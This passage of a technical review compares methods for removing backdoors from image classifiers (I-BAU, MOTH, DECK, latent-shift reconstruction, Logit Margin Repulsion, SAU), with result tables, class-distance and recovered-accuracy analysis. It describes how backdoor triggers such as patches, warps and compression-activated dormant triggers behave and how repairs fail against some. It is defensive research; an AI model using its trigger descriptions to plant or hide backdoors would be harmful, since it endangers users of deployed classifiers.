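The CIFAR-10 results depend on when the repair stops. Zeng and colleagues reported the attack success rate at the point where I-BAU's clean accuracy had dropped to about that of the best rival method. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't tell a defender when to stop.

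They also varied the number of clean images, using a watermark trigger on CIFAR-10.

| Clean images | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.96% | 84.9% |
| 2,500 | 7.0% | 82.2% |
| 500 | 5.2% | 80.1% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 76.9% |

With fewer images, the repair still removed the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy more. With 100 images, Neural Cleanse left ASR at 99.9%. Another method, DeepInspect, reduced it to 1.1%, but clean accuracy fell to 69.5%.

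Sharing the pattern helps explain why so few images can be enough. One shared pattern has 3,072 free numbers, while separate changes for 100 images have 307,200, so the shared pattern has less room to fit the peculiarities of those images. For linear classifiers, Zeng and colleagues prove a bound on the error for new images with the pattern applied. A similar bound for separate changes has an extra factor of √d in one of its terms, where d is the number of input values (√d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image). Their bound for neural networks is weaker than the corresponding bound for ordinary training, so it doesn't explain the 100-image result.

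I-BAU did less well in later tests by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*. Against nine attacks on CIFAR-10, with 1% clean data, average ASR was 15.9% and clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.2%. ASR was below 1% for a warp but 38.7% for a sine wave, even though a sine wave adds the same values to every image and should suit the method. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, an overlay still had an ASR of 90.4%. The paper doesn't give the budget it used, but a budget of 10 is small for 224×224 images, where an overlay at 10% strength can have a length of almost 39. Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so different settings might have produced better results.

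### One pattern for each pair of classes

Tao, Liu and colleagues, in *Model Orthogonalization*, search for patterns between named pairs of classes. They define the class distance from a to b as

‖a → b‖ = min over T of E ‖T(x) − x‖,

where x is an image of class a and T is a transformation that makes the model put such images in class b. To measure it, they take 100 images of class a and look for a patch, with pattern p and mask m, that moves them into class b. The search minimises

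L(patched image, b) + λ · ‖m‖₁,

where ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values and λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The smallest mask that moves 90% of the images gives the class distance, so a larger distance means that an attacker needs a bigger patch.

Class distances can be very small even in models that nobody has attacked. In an ordinary ImageNet model with 224×224-pixel images, Tao and colleagues found a pattern equivalent to about 14×14 pixels that made the model classify over 90% of turtle images as "bird". They call such patterns natural backdoors. Changing "dog" to "cat" took a larger pattern, although dogs and cats look more alike. The distance between two classes can also depend on the direction. In one CIFAR-10 network, the distance between cars and deer was 92 in one direction and 61 in the other.

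Class distance is measured with a single pattern that must make the model classify most images of one class as a chosen other class, so it is not an average of robustness radii. A few ship images can lie very close to the boundary with "bird" even when the distance from "ship" to "bird" is large.

Their repair method, MOTH, works as follows.

1. Find a pattern for each class that moves images from all the other classes into it. The loss on each source class gives a first estimate of which pairs have the most room to grow.
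2. Choose a pair of classes, a and b. In about 70% of rounds, this is the pair with the best prospects so far, and in the rest it is random.
3. Find the smallest pattern from a to b and the smallest from b to a in one joint search, starting from the patterns of earlier rounds.
4. Stamp the patterns on images of the two classes, keep the true labels, and update the weights.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount.

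The joint search matters because pushing the boundary away from one class can push it towards the other. Tao and colleagues increased the average class distance of a CIFAR-10 network by 79% when they trained on one direction at a time, and by 109% with the full method.

Choosing which pairs of classes to push apart mainly saves time. Ten classes make 45 pairs, but the 43 classes of the traffic-sign dataset make 903. Training also separates some pairs much less than others. The distance between deer and horses barely changed, while the distance from birds to horses rose from 37 to 61 in 38 rounds and then stopped growing. Treating all pairs equally gave similar distances on CIFAR-10 but took four times as long. On traffic signs, it took more than 22 times as long, about 28 hours.

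MOTH raised the average class distance of this CIFAR-10 network from 53 to 110, while clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.3%. Accuracy under projected gradient descent did not change, so individual images were no harder to attack even though the classes were farther apart on average. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 gave a class distance of 210 but a clean accuracy of only 74.9%. On images of house numbers, MOTH produced larger class distances than adversarial training and kept higher accuracy.

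Tao and colleagues tested repair on 59 backdoored models that NIST had made for a detection competition. The models classify artificial street signs, and the trigger is a coloured polygon that works on only one source class. With 5% of the training data, MOTH reduced ASR from almost 100% to 1% on average, while clean accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. The best of three other methods left ASR at 26.75%.

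NIST had already adversarially trained these models, and the backdoors still worked almost perfectly. This fits the finding that patch backdoors can survive adversarial training on poisoned data. It is also the best evidence here that searching by class pair finds backdoors that small changes to individual images miss, although MOTH also had the advantage of training only on clean images.

Neural Cleanse removed seven of the 59 backdoors. It generates the smallest pattern once and trains the model against it, but Tao and colleagues point out that this pattern may be a natural backdoor instead of the attacker's. MOTH keeps generating new patterns for different pairs of classes, so it can enlarge a naturally small distance between two classes and then find the planted backdoor.

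Natural similarity between classes limits how far they can be pushed apart. In one of the competition's models without a backdoor, two street signs differed only by an arrow in the centre. MOTH increased the distance between their classes from 1,842 to 3,964, which was still slightly less than the size of an attacker's trigger, 4,215. A small class distance can therefore remain after a successful repair, and it doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

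MOTH is designed for patches that look the same on every image, and it was less reliable against other triggers. It reduced average ASR to 9% for reflections laid over the image, but left ASR between 17.6% and 44.5% for composite triggers, which combine features of ordinary classes. Composite triggers have no small pattern to find, and the network needs many of the same features to classify clean images.

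### Triggers that cover the whole image

Mask size is a poor measure for triggers that change nearly every pixel, because a faint colour filter and a heavy one get about the same size. Using mask size, MOTH still removed most filter backdoors, bringing ASR below 3.1% in 23 of 28 models. When Tao and colleagues instead measured the change in the image's average colour and contrast, ASR fell to nearly zero in 27 models and to about 10% in the other.

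That measure suits colour filters but not warps. *DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) developed a more general version. It runs the original and the changed image through a separate network trained on ImageNet and takes the mean squared difference between the network's internal features for the two images. Under this measure, a larger class distance means that an attacker has to change an image's appearance more, however many pixels the change affects.

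DECK generates substitute triggers with an encoder that turns an image into internal features, a transformation layer that alters those features, and a decoder that turns them back into an image. The encoder and decoder stay the same for every model under repair. DECK trains only the transformation layer, on a small set of clean images, until the model classifies the decoded images of one class as another. It then trains the model on these images with their true labels. The transformation is the same for the whole class, but the pixel changes differ from image to image, as they do with a warp or a filter.

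DECK found a shift in colour tone that made an ordinary ImageNet model classify 96% of fish images as "bird". For one fish image, the shift had a size of 20. Training against universal perturbations increased that size to 23, ordinary adversarial training to 36 and DECK to 62.

Tao and colleagues tested DECK as a repair on 50 models with six kinds of whole-image trigger. It reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.06% to 1.94%, while the best of seven other methods reduced it to 14.58%. In separate tests on models without planted backdoors, hardening lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. DECK should work best when its transformation layer can imitate the attacker's trigger. Tao and colleagues present it as a complement to MOTH, which is better suited to patch triggers.

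### A shift in the network's internal features

A defender who works near the end of the network does not need to imitate the trigger's pixels. Any trigger, whether a patch, an overlay or a warp, can change the predicted class only by changing the list of internal features, x̂, that the last layer takes as input. That layer gives class k the score w_k·x̂ + b_k, where w_k and b_k are the class's weights and bias.

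*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* looks for the smallest single shift s_k that moves the features of every clean image into class k:

minimise ½‖s_k‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(x̂ᵢ + s_k) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

Ignoring the biases, the condition requires class k to score at least as high as each rival class. Because the last layer is linear, the problem is convex and has a single best solution that a standard solver can find. Searches over pixels have no such guarantee. The problem is also small, because only the image that is hardest to move matters for each rival class. With 2,500 images and ten classes, this gives nine conditions instead of 22,500.

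A larger distance here means that a shared shift in the features has to be longer to carry all the clean images into the class. In a backdoored model, the target class should need an unusually short shift. The method converts the lengths into standard scores,

z_k = (‖s_k‖ − average length) / standard deviation,

and flags a class whose score is below a set threshold, −2 on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and −3.5 on Tiny ImageNet. It picked out the right class for all six attacks on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92, and no other class scored below −0.56. The lowest score in a model without a backdoor was −1.48.

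The shift into the flagged class also closely resembles the change the real trigger causes in the features, so the method uses the shift as a substitute trigger. It fine-tunes the model to give clean images their true labels both with and without the shift.

The experiments used 5% of the training data and six attacks, including a patch, an overlay, a warp and input-dependent triggers. As a check, the paper repeated the repair without identifying the target class, using the shift into a random class at each step. The average results for an 18-layer network were as follows:

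| Dataset | No repair | Shift into flagged class | Shift into random classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ASR 99.7%, accuracy 93.7% | ASR 2.4%, accuracy 92.2% | ASR 4.7%, accuracy 90.6% |
| Traffic signs | ASR 99.0%, accuracy 94.2% | ASR 2.4%, accuracy 93.9% | ASR 4.2%, accuracy 93.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ASR 99.8%, accuracy 62.2% | ASR 0.4%, accuracy 58.9% | ASR 3.9%, accuracy 53.8% |

Choosing classes at random worked fairly well because the target class was sometimes chosen. Knowing the target mattered more for clean accuracy, especially with the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, where training against every class lowered clean accuracy by five percentage points more than training against the known target. On CIFAR-10, the patch was the hardest trigger to remove, with an ASR of 10.9%. Wei and colleagues' Shared Adversarial Unlearning had a lower average ASR on CIFAR-10, at 1.1%, but also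 lower clean accuracy, at 90.0%.

The paper leaves models with several target classes to future work. If two of ten classes have equally short shifts, they raise the standard deviation so much that neither can score below −2, however short the shifts are, so the CIFAR-10 threshold would miss both. I-BAU doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't identify a target.

### A wider gap between class scores

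Yang and colleagues work directly with the class scores (logits). Their method, Logit Margin Repulsion (LMR), first identifies a suspected target class c. It trains a copy of the model to misclassify clean images until accuracy is close to chance, then picks the class that still has the highest average log-probability. They reason that this training disrupts the normal features more than the backdoor. This procedure found the right class in every test they report.

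The repair then has two phases. In the first, a penalty applies to every clean image from another class unless its highest rival score exceeds the score for c by at least m₁:

penalty = max(0, z_c − max over j ≠ c of z_j + m₁).

With the default m₁ of 3, an image of a ship that scores 8 for "ship" and 6 for the suspected class "bird" has a penalty of 1. The penalty is zero once the gap between the two scores reaches 3. A second penalty keeps the true class's score above that of its closest competitor, and the usual loss applies only to images from outside class c.

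This phase makes the model worse at recognising real birds. In the second phase, LMR removes the internal features whose weights for class c changed most, then fine-tunes the model on clean images from all classes to restore accuracy.

A larger distance here means that a trigger has to raise the target's score further, relative to its rivals, before the output changes. The supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* shows when the gap is large enough. Let v be the change that the trigger causes in the features, and let b be the highest-scoring class other than c before the trigger is added. The trigger can raise the score of c, relative to its best rival, by at most

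(w_c − w_b)·v ≤ ‖w_c − w_b‖ · ‖v‖.

If the gap on the clean image is larger than the most the trigger can narrow it, the trigger can't move the image into class c. For example, if "ship" leads "bird" by 3 and the trigger can narrow the gap by at most 2.5, "ship" still leads by at least 0.5. This guarantee has the same form as the one for an image whose robustness radius exceeds the trigger length.

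The defender can't check the condition, because v depends on the unknown trigger. Yang and colleagues chose m₁ = 3 because it worked in experiments. Doubling all the weights and biases in the last layer doubles every gap and the trigger's effect without changing any prediction, so a gap isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, and the repair has to do more than rescale the scores. Measurements in the supplement suggest that it does. After the first phase, the trigger changed the features less, and the change pointed less directly towards the target class.

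Yang and colleagues varied m₁ and found unusually direct evidence that the size of the gap matters. They used a low learning rate and only 0.6% clean data so that ordinary fine-tuning would not remove a patch backdoor. They left out the second penalty and measured ASR on two models, one of them a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

| Required gap (m₁) | ASR, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | ASR, vision transformer on ImageNet subset |
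|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 92.7% | 93.1% |
| 1 | 69.6% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 42.8% | 21.4% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 3.4% |

ASR fell as the gap widened, apart from a small rise at the end for the transformer. Clean accuracy changed little. With only the second penalty, which doesn't single out the suspected class, ASR was 9.8% on the first model and 64.9% on the second. With both penalties and m₁ = 10, ASR was below 1% on both models.

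In the main tests, with 1% clean data, LMR reduced average ASR over nine attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.8% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.0%. On the ImageNet subset, average ASR over seven attacks fell from 94.2% to 0.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The attacks included patches, overlays, warps and triggers that vary from image to image. For a patch and one nearly invisible trigger, ten clean images were enough to reduce ASR on CIFAR-10 to about 0.5%, although more images gave better clean accuracy.

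LMR also works against backdoors that stay dormant until the owner compresses the model by rounding its weights or removing some of them. Before compression, adding the trigger has almost no effect, so searching for a small change that moves inputs into the target class may reveal nothing unusual. LMR enlarges the gap between classes whether or not the backdoor is active. When Yang and colleagues repaired three such models and then compressed them, average ASR was 0.7%, compared with 32.3% after repair with I-BAU and 99.8% without repair.

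The guarantee keeps trigger inputs out of the target class, but it doesn't ensure that the model assigns them to their true class. After LMR repaired a vision transformer with a patch backdoor, the model classified 94.0% of trigger inputs correctly, about the same as its clean accuracy. With an overlay backdoor, it classified only 67.6% correctly, although ASR was 0.9% and clean accuracy was still 94.0%.

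## Why do trigger inputs that leave the target class often get another wrong label?

A repair can reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to zero by making the target class unlikely for trigger inputs, without making the true class more likely. The model then outputs the remaining class with the highest score, which may be another wrong class. How often this happens depends on the network, the trigger, the other classes and what the repair trains the model to do.

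### A three-class example

Suppose a classifier has three classes, "ship", "plane" and "bird", and the attacker's target is "bird". The classifier might give one picture of a ship the following scores.

| Image and model | Ship | Plane | Bird | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, backdoored model | 6 | 4 | 1 | Ship |
| Trigger input, backdoored model | 3 | 4 | 10 | Bird |
| Trigger input, after a repair that only lowers "bird" | 3 | 4 | 2 | Plane |
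| Trigger input, after a repair that also restores "ship" | 6 | 4 | 2 | Ship |

In the backdoored model, the trigger adds 9 points to "bird" and subtracts 3 from "ship". Losing those 3 points does not affect the output while "bird" is far ahead, but it determines the output once "bird" has dropped. Both repairs have an ASR of zero on this picture, and only recovered accuracy distinguishes them.

The trigger input starts inside the region of images that the model labels "bird". As a repair shrinks that region, the boundary moves past the trigger input, which then gets the label of the class on the other side. With two classes, that has to be the true class. With ten classes, it could also be any of the eight wrong classes other than "bird", and with 200 classes there are 198 such wrong classes.

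Before any defence, trigger inputs that an attack pushes out of the target class mostly return to their true class, so the true class is often the nearest other class. But a repair moves the decision boundaries and can change which class is next to the trigger input.

### Three types of adversarial example

Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), the repair method of Wei and colleagues, is designed to allow trigger inputs to get a wrong label other than the target class. It is based on the fact that adversarial risk is a loose upper bound on the attack success rate (ASR), because adversarial risk also counts many errors unrelated to the backdoor.

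SAU finds the relevant errors by comparing the model under repair with a frozen copy of the backdoored model. Suppose a change to a picture of a ship makes the model under repair give a wrong label. There are three possibilities.

| Type | Example output of backdoored copy | Example output of model under repair |
|---|---|---|
| I: both models give the same wrong label | Bird | Bird |
| II: only the model under repair is wrong | Ship | Bird |
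| III: the models give different wrong labels | Bird | Plane |

Wei and colleagues call type I a shared adversarial example, meaning that both models give it the same wrong label. Each image still gets its own change, unlike I-BAU, which uses one pattern for all images.

If the trigger worked on an image before the repair, the backdoored copy labels the trigger input "bird". If the trigger still works after the repair, the repaired model also labels the input "bird", which makes the input type I. Types II and III therefore add nothing to the ASR on such images. But a trigger input that has moved from "bird" to "plane" is type III, so the errors SAU leaves out include the ones that lower recovered accuracy.

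### A tighter bound on the attack success rate

Leaving out types II and III gives a smaller quantity, the sub-adversarial risk. It is the share of images outside the target class that meet one of two conditions:

- the trigger worked on the image before the repair, and some allowed change produces a type I error;
- the trigger did not work on the image before the repair, and some allowed change produces any error.

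If the trigger is among the allowed changes, then

ASR ≤ sub-adversarial risk ≤ adversarial risk.

Suppose the trigger originally worked on 950 of 1,000 images, and allowed changes can cause some error on 900 of the 1,000. The adversarial risk then limits the ASR to 90%. If type I errors are possible on only 60 of the 950 images, and errors of any type are possible on 40 of the other 50, the new limit is 10% (100 of 1,000 images).

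The defender can't compute this risk because they don't know the trigger or the target class. SAU instead looks for type I errors on all its clean images, as if the trigger had worked on every one. In the example, this can understate the sub-adversarial risk by at most 5 percentage points, the share of images on which the trigger failed. Including clean images from the target class also changes the figure slightly.

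### The algorithm

SAU works as follows.

1. Make two copies of the backdoored model. Freeze one and repair the other.
2. For each clean image in a batch, use projected gradient descent to find a change that fools both models while keeping their outputs similar. Wei and colleagues used five steps.
3. Record the class ỹ that the frozen copy gives the changed image. If ỹ is the true label, leave the changed image out of the update.
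4. Update the other copy to classify the clean images correctly and to give ỹ a lower probability on the changed images.
5. Go back to step 2 with the next batch.

At first the two models are identical, so any change to an image that causes an error in one causes the same error in the other. As the repair proceeds, the search has to find errors that both models still make. Wei and colleagues went through the clean images 100 times on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and 20 times on Tiny ImageNet.

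### Two acceptable outcomes

For a changed image x̃, step 4 uses the loss

L = −log(1 − p_ỹ(x̃)),

where p_ỹ is the probability that the model under repair gives to the frozen copy's wrong label. The loss falls whenever this probability falls, wherever the probability goes instead. Wei and colleagues say explicitly that they seek a model that either classifies the changed image correctly or classifies it differently from the backdoored model.

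The derivative of the loss shows which alternatives gain. If training could adjust the class scores directly, each step would lower the score of ỹ and raise the score of every other class k in proportion to

p_k / (1 − p_ỹ),

which is that class's share of the remaining probability. For the trigger input in the example, with scores of 3, 4 and 10, "plane" has 73% of the probability that "bird" leaves over, and "ship" has 27%. A step would therefore raise "plane" almost three times as much as "ship". The usual loss on the true label would raise "ship" and lower both of the others.

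Training adjusts weights that affect all the class scores together. SAU also trains on clean ships labelled "ship", which may bring ships with the trigger back to that class. The loss allows a trigger input to end up in a third class but doesn't guarantee it.

Requiring the true label would have a cost. Wei and colleagues tested this on Tiny ImageNet by replacing each half of SAU with the corresponding half of ordinary adversarial training. These are averages over three triggers:

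| Changed images | Training goal | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool both models alike | Avoid the backdoored model's label (SAU) | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| Fool both models alike | Output the true label | 37.4% | 0.7% |
| Fool the model under repair | Avoid the backdoored model's label | 52.9% | 55.5% |
| Fool the model under repair | Output the true label | 46.6% | 18.1% |

Most of the fall in ASR comes from the choice of changed images. Requiring the model to give SAU's images their true label reduced clean accuracy by almost 14 percentage points and didn't lower ASR further. It might have raised recovered accuracy, but Wei and colleagues don't report that score for this experiment.

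### Recovered accuracy across datasets

In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data and the defender had a clean set of 5%. Wei and colleagues used seven triggers on CIFAR-10 and six on each of the other datasets. They tested an 18-layer ResNet and VGG19, an older 19-layer network. The table gives average results for SAU, I-BAU and Neural Cleanse.

| Dataset and network | SAU: clean accuracy | SAU: ASR | SAU: recovered | Neural Cleanse: ASR | Neural Cleanse: recovered | I-BAU: ASR | I-BAU: recovered |
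|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 90.4% | 2.5% | 79.7% | 30.0% | 63.1% | 15.3% | 65.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 85.0% | 3.9% | 49.7% | 55.4% | 36.8% | 44.5% | 43.8% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet | 97.3% | 0.7% | 63.3% | 1.6% | 86.1% | 17.9% | 63.8% |
| Traffic signs, VGG19 | 96.0% | 2.5% | 39.9% | 3.9% | 78.5% | 3.4% | 58.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | 52.5% | 14.6% | 33.6% | 38.8% | 31.6% | 84.2% | 9.3% |
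| Tiny ImageNet, VGG19 | 38.6% | 4.2% | 17.5% | 0.5% | 19.4% | 88.5% | 5.2% |

SAU had the highest recovered accuracy of the three on CIFAR-10, but Neural Cleanse was far ahead on traffic signs. Neural Cleanse has low averages on CIFAR-10 partly because it returns a model unchanged if it finds no backdoor. With the ResNet, this left the overlay and sine-wave backdoors fully active. On Tiny ImageNet, I-BAU's recovered accuracy was low because it mostly failed to stop the backdoors, rather than because trigger inputs left the target class and got another wrong label.

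Ordinary mistakes explain much of the low recovered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. After SAU, the ResNet put 52% of trigger inputs in a third class, but it also misclassified about 47% of clean images. On traffic signs, it put 36% of trigger inputs in a third class and misclassified fewer than 3% of clean images. The excess over ordinary error was larger on traffic signs, which have 43 classes, than on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200, so it does not simply grow with the number of classes.

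The network mattered at least as much. On CIFAR-10, SAU left 18% of trigger inputs in a third class with the ResNet and 46% with VGG19, although the classes were the same. Wei and colleagues don't explain this difference. They also don't report which third classes the images went to, so the idea that neighbouring classes take over the target's region is plausible but untested.

Recovered accuracy also varied more than ASR with the search settings. Across five combinations of norm, limit and step size on CIFAR-10, SAU's average ASR stayed between 2.4% and 2.7%, while recovered accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 79.7%.

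### Errors from the trigger and errors from the repair

A trigger can cause errors simply by covering or distorting the object. The best way to measure this would be to test an unpoisoned model on the same trigger inputs, but Wei and colleagues didn't include one. The next best way is to compare different repairs of the same backdoored model. If one repaired model classifies a trigger input correctly, the trigger has not hidden the object beyond recognition.

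The following cases all have an ASR below 1.5% after both repairs.

| Trigger, dataset and network | SAU: clean accuracy | SAU: recovered | Neural Cleanse: clean accuracy | Neural Cleanse: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 86.7% | 32.8% | 87.9% | 88.0% |
| Image-dependent pattern, traffic signs, VGG19 | 96.5% | 11.3% | 96.7% | 94.2% |
| Smooth pattern, traffic signs, ResNet | 96.1% | 16.9% | 98.0% | 77.4% |
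| Patch, Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | 51.5% | 51.2% | 51.5% | 50.8% |
| Patch, Tiny ImageNet, VGG19 | 38.3% | 14.3% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Overlay, Tiny ImageNet, VGG19 | 38.2% | 6.1% | 35.9% | 18.9% |

The patch on CIFAR-10 covers 9 of 1,024 pixels. After Neural Cleanse, the model recognised images with the patch as accurately as clean ones, so the patch hides almost nothing the model needs. After SAU, the model gave about two thirds of the same images a label that was neither the true class nor the target class.

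The gap is even larger for the image-dependent pattern on traffic signs. Neural Cleanse recovered 94.2% of the trigger inputs and SAU recovered 11.3%, so at least 83% were recognisable but had the wrong label after SAU. The two repaired models had almost the same clean accuracy and ASR, so those scores don't show this difference.

With a patch trigger on Tiny ImageNet, SAU's result depended on the network. The repaired ResNet classified nearly as many trigger inputs correctly as clean images. On VGG19, Neural Cleanse lowered clean accuracy more than SAU did, but gave the correct label to almost twice as many trigger inputs.

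The overlay is a less clear case. Even after Neural Cleanse, the model correctly classified only about half as many trigger inputs as clean images. Wei and colleagues used an overlay at 20% strength, which is easy to see, and the overlay itself may cause some of these errors. Neural Cleanse trains the model to give the true label despite a reconstructed trigger, so its model may classify trigger inputs more accurately than a model that was never poisoned.

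A weakly poisoned model is a closer substitute for an unpoisoned one. When the attacker poisoned only 1% of CIFAR-10 with a WaNet warp, ASR was 12.6% and recovered accuracy was 79.9% before any repair. The model correctly classified 91% of the warped images that it did not assign to the target class, which is about the same as its accuracy on clean images. The warp therefore hides very little of the information needed to classify CIFAR-10 images.

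The sine wave trigger on CIFAR-10 does not seem to hide the picture. None of the seven repair methods in the comparison recovered more than 64.2% of its trigger inputs with the ResNet, but Wei and colleagues also tested all-to-all attacks, in which the trigger makes the model output the next class in the list, so that class 3 becomes class 4. There, I-BAU recovered 86.3% of images with the sine wave and SAU 85.1%.

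The difference probably comes from what the network had to learn. To output the class after "ship", it must recognise the ship under the wave. With a single target class, it can output the target as soon as it detects the wave, without recognising anything underneath. Some third-class errors may therefore occur because the network wasn't trained to recognise objects in the distorted images, which would also be true of an unpoisoned model.

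Third-class errors also occur with methods that don't use SAU's loss. I-BAU trains with true labels, but after it repaired VGG19 on traffic signs, the smooth pattern had an ASR of 0.8% and a recovered accuracy of only 22.4%. I-BAU's substitute pattern may have differed too much from the real trigger for the model to learn to ignore the trigger.

Fine-pruning, which removes units that clean images barely activate and then retrains the network, gives the most extreme case. Against the WaNet warp on Tiny ImageNet, it reduced ASR to 3.9% but restored the correct label for only 2.4% of trigger inputs. About 94% got a label that was neither the target nor the correct one. Clean accuracy was 53.8%. Another pruning method, applied to the same backdoored model, restored the correct label for 55.1% of trigger inputs.

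### Is a different wrong label a success?

One view is that a defence succeeds when the attacker can no longer choose the output. Someone who wears a trigger to pass as a company director at a locked door gains nothing if the system identifies them as an intern with no access. Wei, Liu and Zha (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, define the ideal repair as a low loss on clean images and a high loss for the target label on trigger inputs, with no term for a trigger input's true label. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) likewise evaluates repairs by clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR).

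On a stricter view, the model should classify images with a trigger correctly. A car that reads a stop sign as "priority road" is in danger even if the attacker wanted "speed limit". Some attackers may want any error. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) includes an untargeted backdoor in a text classifier, made by giving random wrong labels to news items that contain the trigger word. An ASR defined by one target class can't measure such an attack.

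*BDFirewall* (2025), a defence that cleans images before they reach the model, uses recovered accuracy to check whether cleaning has restored an image's original features. Wei and colleagues also apply the stricter standard when they evaluate SAU. They describe high recovered accuracy together with low ASR as the sign of an effective repair, although their training objective is less strict.

A low ASR is enough if the only threat is an attacker who needs one particular class. For most other uses, the stricter view is more convincing, because a trigger that still causes errors on demand gives the attacker some control. After SAU repaired VGG19 on traffic signs, the model misclassified about 89% of images with the image-dependent trigger, compared with 3.5% of clean images. If most of those errors went to one class, an attacker who could test the model might be able to use that class as a new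 target.

Errors that the trigger would cause in any model should not count against a repair. Recovered accuracy should therefore be close to an unpoisoned model's accuracy on the same trigger inputs, which may be lower than that model's clean accuracy.

The choice of score can change which method looks best. Many papers combine ASR and clean accuracy into a defence effectiveness rating:

DER = (drop in ASR − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

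where a rise in either score counts as a drop of zero. Against the image-dependent trigger on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, fine-pruning had the highest DER of the seven methods, 0.991, but recovered only 44.5% of trigger inputs. Neural Cleanse had a slightly lower DER of 0.988 and recovered 90.9%.

### Recovered accuracy in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often leave out recovered accuracy, although it is one of BackdoorBench's standard scores. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* that repair studies typically report ASR and overall clean accuracy. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) uses clean accuracy, ASR and DER as its main measures.

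Wei, Liu and Zha evaluate their method, D3, with the same three measures. D3 moves some of the model's weights as far as possible from their backdoored values while limiting the loss on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it reduced average ASR to 0.5% with a clean accuracy of 91.9%. A plot of the network's internal features suggests that images with a patch returned to the clusters of their true classes, but it covers only one attack and doesn't show what share of these images the model labelled correctly.

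SAU's results are also harder to check without recovered accuracy. In the D3 experiments, SAU had an average ASR of 1.0% on the same seven CIFAR-10 triggers. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports 10.8% over ten triggers, including 35.2% for the sine wave, and a clean accuracy of 84.4%. SAU's ASR varies between these experiments, but the figures don't show whether the trigger inputs that left the target class got their true labels back.

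Yang and colleagues' work on Logit Margin Repulsion is an exception. With their method, recovered accuracy nearly matched clean accuracy for a patch trigger but fell well short of it for an overlay trigger. Even a recent method with a very low ASR can therefore leave many trigger inputs with a wrong label other than the target class.

The choice of datasets may also hide the problem. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. With the ResNet, SAU's third-class errors were twice as common on traffic signs as on CIFAR-10, even though the model makes very few mistakes on clean traffic-sign images.

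## When does the defence overfit, and what does it cost on clean images?

A defence overfits when it works on its training data but not on new data. The robustness radius may grow around the defender's clean images but not around other images. The model may resist the patterns generated during training but still respond to the real trigger. In robust overfitting, robustness on test images falls while robustness on training images keeps rising. Most defences lower clean accuracy, whether or not they overfit.

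### Overfitting to a small clean set

Wei and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 models using different numbers of clean images. These are SAU's average results for a patch, an overlay and a smooth pattern.

| Clean images | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 92.7% | 98.1% |
| 2,500 | 89.5% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 88.7% | 3.5% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 69.5% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 9.0% |

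Clean accuracy falls long before ASR rises. With one image per class, the model misclassifies half of clean images, so its fairly low ASR means little. With the overlay, for example, ASR was zero but clean accuracy was only 43.5%.

These scores don't measure how far the radius grew around new images, and nobody seems to have compared the radius there with the radius around the defender's images. The closest evidence is a plot showing that the repaired and backdoored models shared fewer errors on test images as SAU ran, so at least part of the protection extended to images outside the clean set.

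Small clean sets also cause a problem with batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales internal features using averages from the training data. A few hundred clean and altered images give poor estimates of those averages, which can ruin accuracy on new images. Wei and colleagues therefore froze the averages during repair, as the I-BAU code does.

The source of the images matters as well as their number. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fixed the clean set at 5% of the training data and varied its source. They tested seven repair methods against seven attacks and ran each experiment five times.

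Clean images that the model had seen in training preserved accuracy best with every method, but they didn't always remove the backdoor. For example, ordinary fine-tuning on them had trouble removing a backdoor triggered by an overlay, and unseen images worked better. Wei, Yang and colleagues suggest that unseen images push the weights farther from their backdoored values. But against attacks where seen images already worked well, unseen images sometimes made the attack success rate less predictable.

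The table gives results for a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of unseen images. ANP is a method that prunes suspicious units.

| Clean set | Fine-tuning: accuracy | Fine-tuning: ASR | SAU: accuracy | SAU: ASR | ANP: accuracy | ANP: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images held back from training | 88.7% | 1.9% | 86.8% | 0.7% | 89.0% | 1.3% |
| Images with altered brightness | 88.2% | 1.6% | 87.6% | 1.7% | 86.9% | 0.3% |
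| Images from a generative model | 86.2% | 3.2% | 88.5% | 0.4% | 88.4% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet photographs, reduced in size | 76.4% | 1.7% | 79.9% | 0.8% | 82.7% | 0.0% |

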